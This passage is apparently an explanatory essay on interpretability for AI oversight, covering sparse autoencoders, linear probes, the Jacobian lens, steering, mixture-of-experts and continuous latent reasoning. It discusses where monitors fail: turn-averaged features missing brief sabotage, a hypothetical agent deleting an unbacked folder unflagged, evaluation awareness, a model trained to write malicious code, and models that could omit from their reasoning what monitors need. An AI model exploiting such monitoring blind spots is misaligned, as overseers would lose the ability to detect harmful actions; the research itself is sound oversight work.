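If a feature for a hostile tone is active at strength 1 throughout a turn, its average is also 1, but a feature for sabotage that is active at strength 10 on only 5 of 1,000 tokens averages 0.05. Averaging probes have the same weakness on long inputs to Gemini. An auditor could use turn-averaged latents to find unusual turns and ordinary latents to examine them, but might miss a turn whose one suspicious moment barely changed the average.

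### An SAE for a trillion-parameter model

In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes work on Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The difficulty was collecting activations fast enough. At 100 tokens per second, 3 billion tokens would take almost a year. Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for running large models efficiently, to also copy activations from one layer to disk. The modified program processed 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines could collect 3 billion activations in about six hours, and the compressed data took up about 33 terabytes.

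The engineers reported measurements of this collection system, but only demonstrated the interpretability results. They trained an SAE on the activations, showed some of its latents and used them to steer the model's reasoning as the model wrote it. They reported no reconstruction error, no test of whether the latents' labels were accurate and no success rate for steering. The work therefore shows that training an SAE on a model of this size is practical, but not how much of the model the SAE captures. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their GPT-4 SAE, about 13 times as many as Goodfire collected in what it calls an initial pass.

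Goodfire draws too strong a contrast when it says that steering can change the reasoning itself, whereas prompting generally changes only the final output. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the prompt told the model to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain keyword. Mythos 5.1 followed these rules more successfully than all earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview. A fair test of Goodfire's claim would compare the reasoning in runs given an instruction with the reasoning in runs given a steering vector with the same aim.

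### Do directions survive post-training?

Developers often want to reuse a probe or dictionary from an earlier version of a model, because making a new one takes labels or a lot of compute. Some evidence suggests that directions last. For example, persona vectors from early in pre-training could still steer later assistants. Wu and Wei trained a new probe for each model, so their good results on assistant models don't show that an old probe would have worked.

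SAEs also find similar concepts in several Claude models. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found latents for eyes, mouths and ears in models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. One latent was active on prose about eyes in several languages, on "@" signs used as eyes in a face made of typed characters, and on circles used as eyes in SVG image code. The latent depended on context, since an "@" alone did not activate it. Steering the Sonnet 4.5 base model against a "say smile" latent changed the smile in a drawing to a frown, and steering at half that strength produced a straight mouth.

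Tarng and colleagues found that latents that promote a word worked better for steering than latents that detect the concept in the input, as Arad and colleagues had found in smaller models. These examples suggest that similar latents recur as developers update their models. They don't show that the same vector works in two models, because each model had its own SAE.

Even if the direction itself stays the same, a probe's threshold may not. Suppose post-training adds the same vector c to every activation. A probe with weights w then gives

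w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c,

so every score rises by w·c. The ranking of the examples doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC. But suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. About 0.003% of harmless texts cause false alarms. If post-training raises every score by 2, about 2.3% do. A developer who checked only the AUROC would miss this, though a small number of new harmless examples would be enough to reset the threshold.

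Labels can go out of date in a similar way. During reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the attempts. At the start of this stage, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic found that this rate stayed fairly constant through training. In environments that test alignment and good behaviour, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. A latent labelled "evaluation awareness" from blackmail tests might be active during much ordinary coding, where expecting a grader is harmless. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative.

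### Words a model is ready to say

The clearest comparison of a base model with its post-trained version comes from a new linear tool. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens finds a direction for each token in the vocabulary without labelled examples. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

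J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and token t changes the final activation at the same token or a later one, t′. The average covers many token positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and applies the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context.

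The logit lens skips the multiplication by J_ℓ, so it works badly if middle layers arrange information differently from the last layer. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the later layers swap them on average. A middle activation of (3, 0) then has the same effect on the output as a final activation of (0, 3). The Jacobian lens would swap the numbers before decoding them, but the logit lens would decode (3, 0) directly and could give the wrong word.

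On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readout included words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. While the model counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done". In alignment tests it included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could lead to malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readout included "secretly" and "trick".

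Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its post-trained version and found that the directions came to reflect the assistant's point of view. After post-training, representations of concern or empathy appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. These reactions would be rare in the activations used to train an SAE on the base model alone, so the SAE might have no latent for them or represent them poorly. This is a good reason to train SAEs on a post-training snapshot, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

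The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and the lens then showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those contexts. Removing these representations mostly undid the improvement. Training can therefore change which directions are active in a situation even if the training data has no examples of the desired behaviour in that situation.

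The lens cannot read most of the model's features. Its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, and the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. When the researchers suppressed the features it can read, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. The lens may therefore be better for monitoring unspoken plans than automatic processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the readable features with the small share of brain activity that people can describe and control.

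### Reasoning over many tokens

A model that reasons at length can write down an intermediate result and use it hundreds of tokens later. Most probes and SAEs process one token at a time, so they can miss a property that depends on two distant tokens. For example, an AI agent might note that a folder has no backup, and much later write a command to delete the folder. Neither the note nor the command is alarming alone, so a monitor that takes the highest score over all tokens might not flag the deletion.

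If the model connects the two facts before deleting the folder, attention has to bring them together at some token. A probe at that token could read the result if the model stores it linearly. Llama-3.1-8B does something similar when it combines "six" and "August" at the last token of a question about months. But the model might write the command without representing that the command will destroy the only copy. Then no activation would represent the danger, and a monitor would have to infer it from the text.

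The written reasoning therefore remains useful, but monitoring it may be getting less reliable. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1's improved ability to follow rules about its reasoning as weak evidence for this, since a model that can follow such rules could leave out what a monitor needs.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, looked for latents specific to long reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained one SAE on the model's activations during written reasoning and another on its activations when it had to answer mathematics problems directly. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 20 active per token by the end of training. Among each SAE's 20 most active latents, activity was more concentrated during reasoning, with a lower average strength (about 9, compared with 11.7 for direct answers) but a higher maximum (about 75, compared with 60).

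Some of this contrast may come from the SAEs themselves, because the two were trained on different data with different settings, and SAEs can learn different latents even from the same data. Running one SAE on both kinds of text would show how much of the contrast remains.

Suppressing each of the three most active latents during reasoning made the model worse at formatting its mathematics and marking its final answer. Suppressing one of them also made the model's reasoning longer and more repetitive. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on a fragile balance among a few specialised latents. But the strongest latent was almost equally strong on easy, medium and hard problems (75.2, 72.8 and 73.9), so it may represent something general, such as that the text is written reasoning. Any equally large change to the activations might also have done similar damage. The study shows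 that SAEs can find latents that matter during reasoning, but it doesn't show that any of them represents a step in an argument.

### Experts and compressed memories

Mixture-of-experts models have caused little visible trouble so far. Truth probes worked well on the two that Wu and Wei tested, and Kimi K2 Thinking is also a mixture of experts. But the design could cause a problem for steering. A router chooses experts for each token by comparing scores such as r₁·h and r₂·h, where h is the activation and each expert has its own vector r. Adding αv to h changes these scores by α(r₁·v) and α(r₂·v), which could change which experts the router chooses.

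Suppose two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and only the higher-scoring one runs. If steering lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.2, the second expert runs instead. A small increase in steering strength could therefore change the output abruptly, because the token passes through different weights. Real models usually combine the outputs of several experts, which makes a single switch less drastic. A developer could check for this problem by counting how many expert choices change at each steering strength.

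Linear attention changes how a model remembers earlier tokens. Ordinary attention keeps a separate key vector and value vector for each token, and the memory grows with the text. Linear attention adds them all into one matrix of fixed size:

S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Here k₁ and v₁ are the key and value of the first token. A later token with query q retrieves

Sq = (k₁·q)v₁ + (k₂·q)v₂ + …

If q matches the first key and is perpendicular to the rest, the result is just the first value. Otherwise the result also includes parts of other tokens' values. Overlapping features cause the same kind of interference, but here the overlap is between the keys of different tokens. Once the text has more tokens than a key has dimensions, the keys cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

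Probes and SAEs usually read the residual stream, not the matrix S. They can detect a retrieved value at the token that uses it, but may miss it while it is still stored in S. Tracing the value back to an earlier token is also harder than with ordinary attention, which keeps the tokens separate. Many versions use gates that shrink old entries, which makes them more like the recurrent networks that store position by magnitude, so the same kind of nonlinear code could in principle develop in S.

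For this reason many developers build hybrids, which keep ordinary attention in some layers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use linear attention in about three quarters of their layers, and Wu and Wei's linear truth probes were very accurate on them. But the truth task uses short statements, so this result is only weak evidence that the tools can follow information stored in S for thousands of tokens.

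### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models reason without writing every step as text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, describes one such model, Coconut. An ordinary model converts its final activation into a token and uses that token as the next input. Coconut uses the final activation itself as the next input for several steps, then returns to text for the answer.

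A probe or an SAE can still read these activations. In one Coconut example, the model had to work out how far someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints on each of three days. Applying the output matrix to the first continuous step gave high scores to "180" and "9", the two possible intermediate results (3 × 60 and 3 × 3). The vector kept both options open, whereas written reasoning would have had to start with one.

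The vectors could be harder to read if they carry several options at once. When a model chooses a token, the text it reads next leaves out the alternatives, but a continuous vector can pass them all on. If ten options each need 20 active features, the vector may have 200 active features instead of 20, which would make the typical interference about three times as large by the √(k/d) rule.

The loss of text would also make the tools harder to train and check. With written reasoning, a researcher can mark the sentence where a plan becomes deceptive and use the model's activations on that sentence as a labelled example. Continuous reasoning has no sentence to mark, so the label has to come from the final answer or from an experiment that changes one of the vectors. Written reasoning has so far remained competitive. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a small model solved about 34%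 with Coconut and 43% when it wrote out its reasoning.

### Concepts without names

All three tools require a person or a language model to recognise the concept, either to choose examples or to label a latent. A very capable model might use a concept from an undiscovered theory of chemistry. An SAE could have a latent for it, but the examples that activate it most strongly would look to a chemist like a list of unrelated molecules. The Jacobian lens avoids the need for recognition by using the model's own vocabulary, so it can at best approximately describe a concept that has no word.

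In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger describes a conjecture by Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, about how interpretability changes as models become more capable. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand, and more capable ones are harder because their concepts are confused. With further progress, the concepts become clear and resemble human ones, so the models become easier to interpret again. Beyond human ability, the concepts become increasingly alien and the models become harder to interpret.

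Better probe results on larger models are consistent with the rising part of this curve, but they can't rule out the later decline, because the probes test only concepts that people chose and labeled. Successive models could represent truth, harm and grammar more clearly while doing more of their important reasoning with concepts that no benchmark includes.

Chess offers a way to study such concepts, because programs already play far better than people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a vector v satisfying

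v·h⁺ ≥ v·h⁻

for each pair of activations, where h⁺ comes from the preferred line and h⁻ from the worse one. Among the vectors that satisfied this, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The labels came from AlphaZero's own preferences, so nobody had to name the concept first.

The researchers kept only vectors for concepts that seemed new and teachable. They tested for novelty by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games. A concept counted as teachable if another version of the network could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in other positions. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better on new puzzles afterward.

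People can therefore learn something from a direction nobody had labelled. But four players are a small sample, and practice alone may explain part of the improvement. Chess is an unusually favourable case, because AlphaZero's search supplies the contrasting examples and a strong program can check the answers. An overseer trying to learn an unfamiliar concept from a language model's plans would often have no reliable way to check the answer.

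### Will models converge on our concepts?

The problem would be smaller if capable systems tended to use the same concepts as people. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. For most systems, only a few facts matter to anything far away. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects. Any learner that needs to predict those effects, whether a person or a neural network, has a reason to represent temperature and pressure.

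*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve. Using captioned images, the study compared each image's nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and measured how many were the same. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

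Later tests have given mixed results. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translated text vectors from one model into those of another without training on matching pairs of texts, which would be very hard if the models arranged meanings differently. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity measures rise with network size even without real agreement. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but not the agreement about which items are close neighbours.

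A linear probe uses a boundary to separate a whole set of examples, and two models can agree about which examples are near neighbours without sharing that boundary. Rift's deception probe is more direct evidence that one useful distinction can transfer between model families, but it uses shared reference points, so the models' original vectors don't have to match.

Models may also share concepts with one another that aren't human ones. Language models could resemble one another because they learn from overlapping collections of human text, and still develop the same unfamiliar concepts later. AlphaZero is a better test of whether models converge with people, because it learned without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al.) found that linear probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Schut and colleagues then found other concepts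 that human games did not seem to contain. A system can therefore share many concepts with people and still have others that nobody would have labels ready for.
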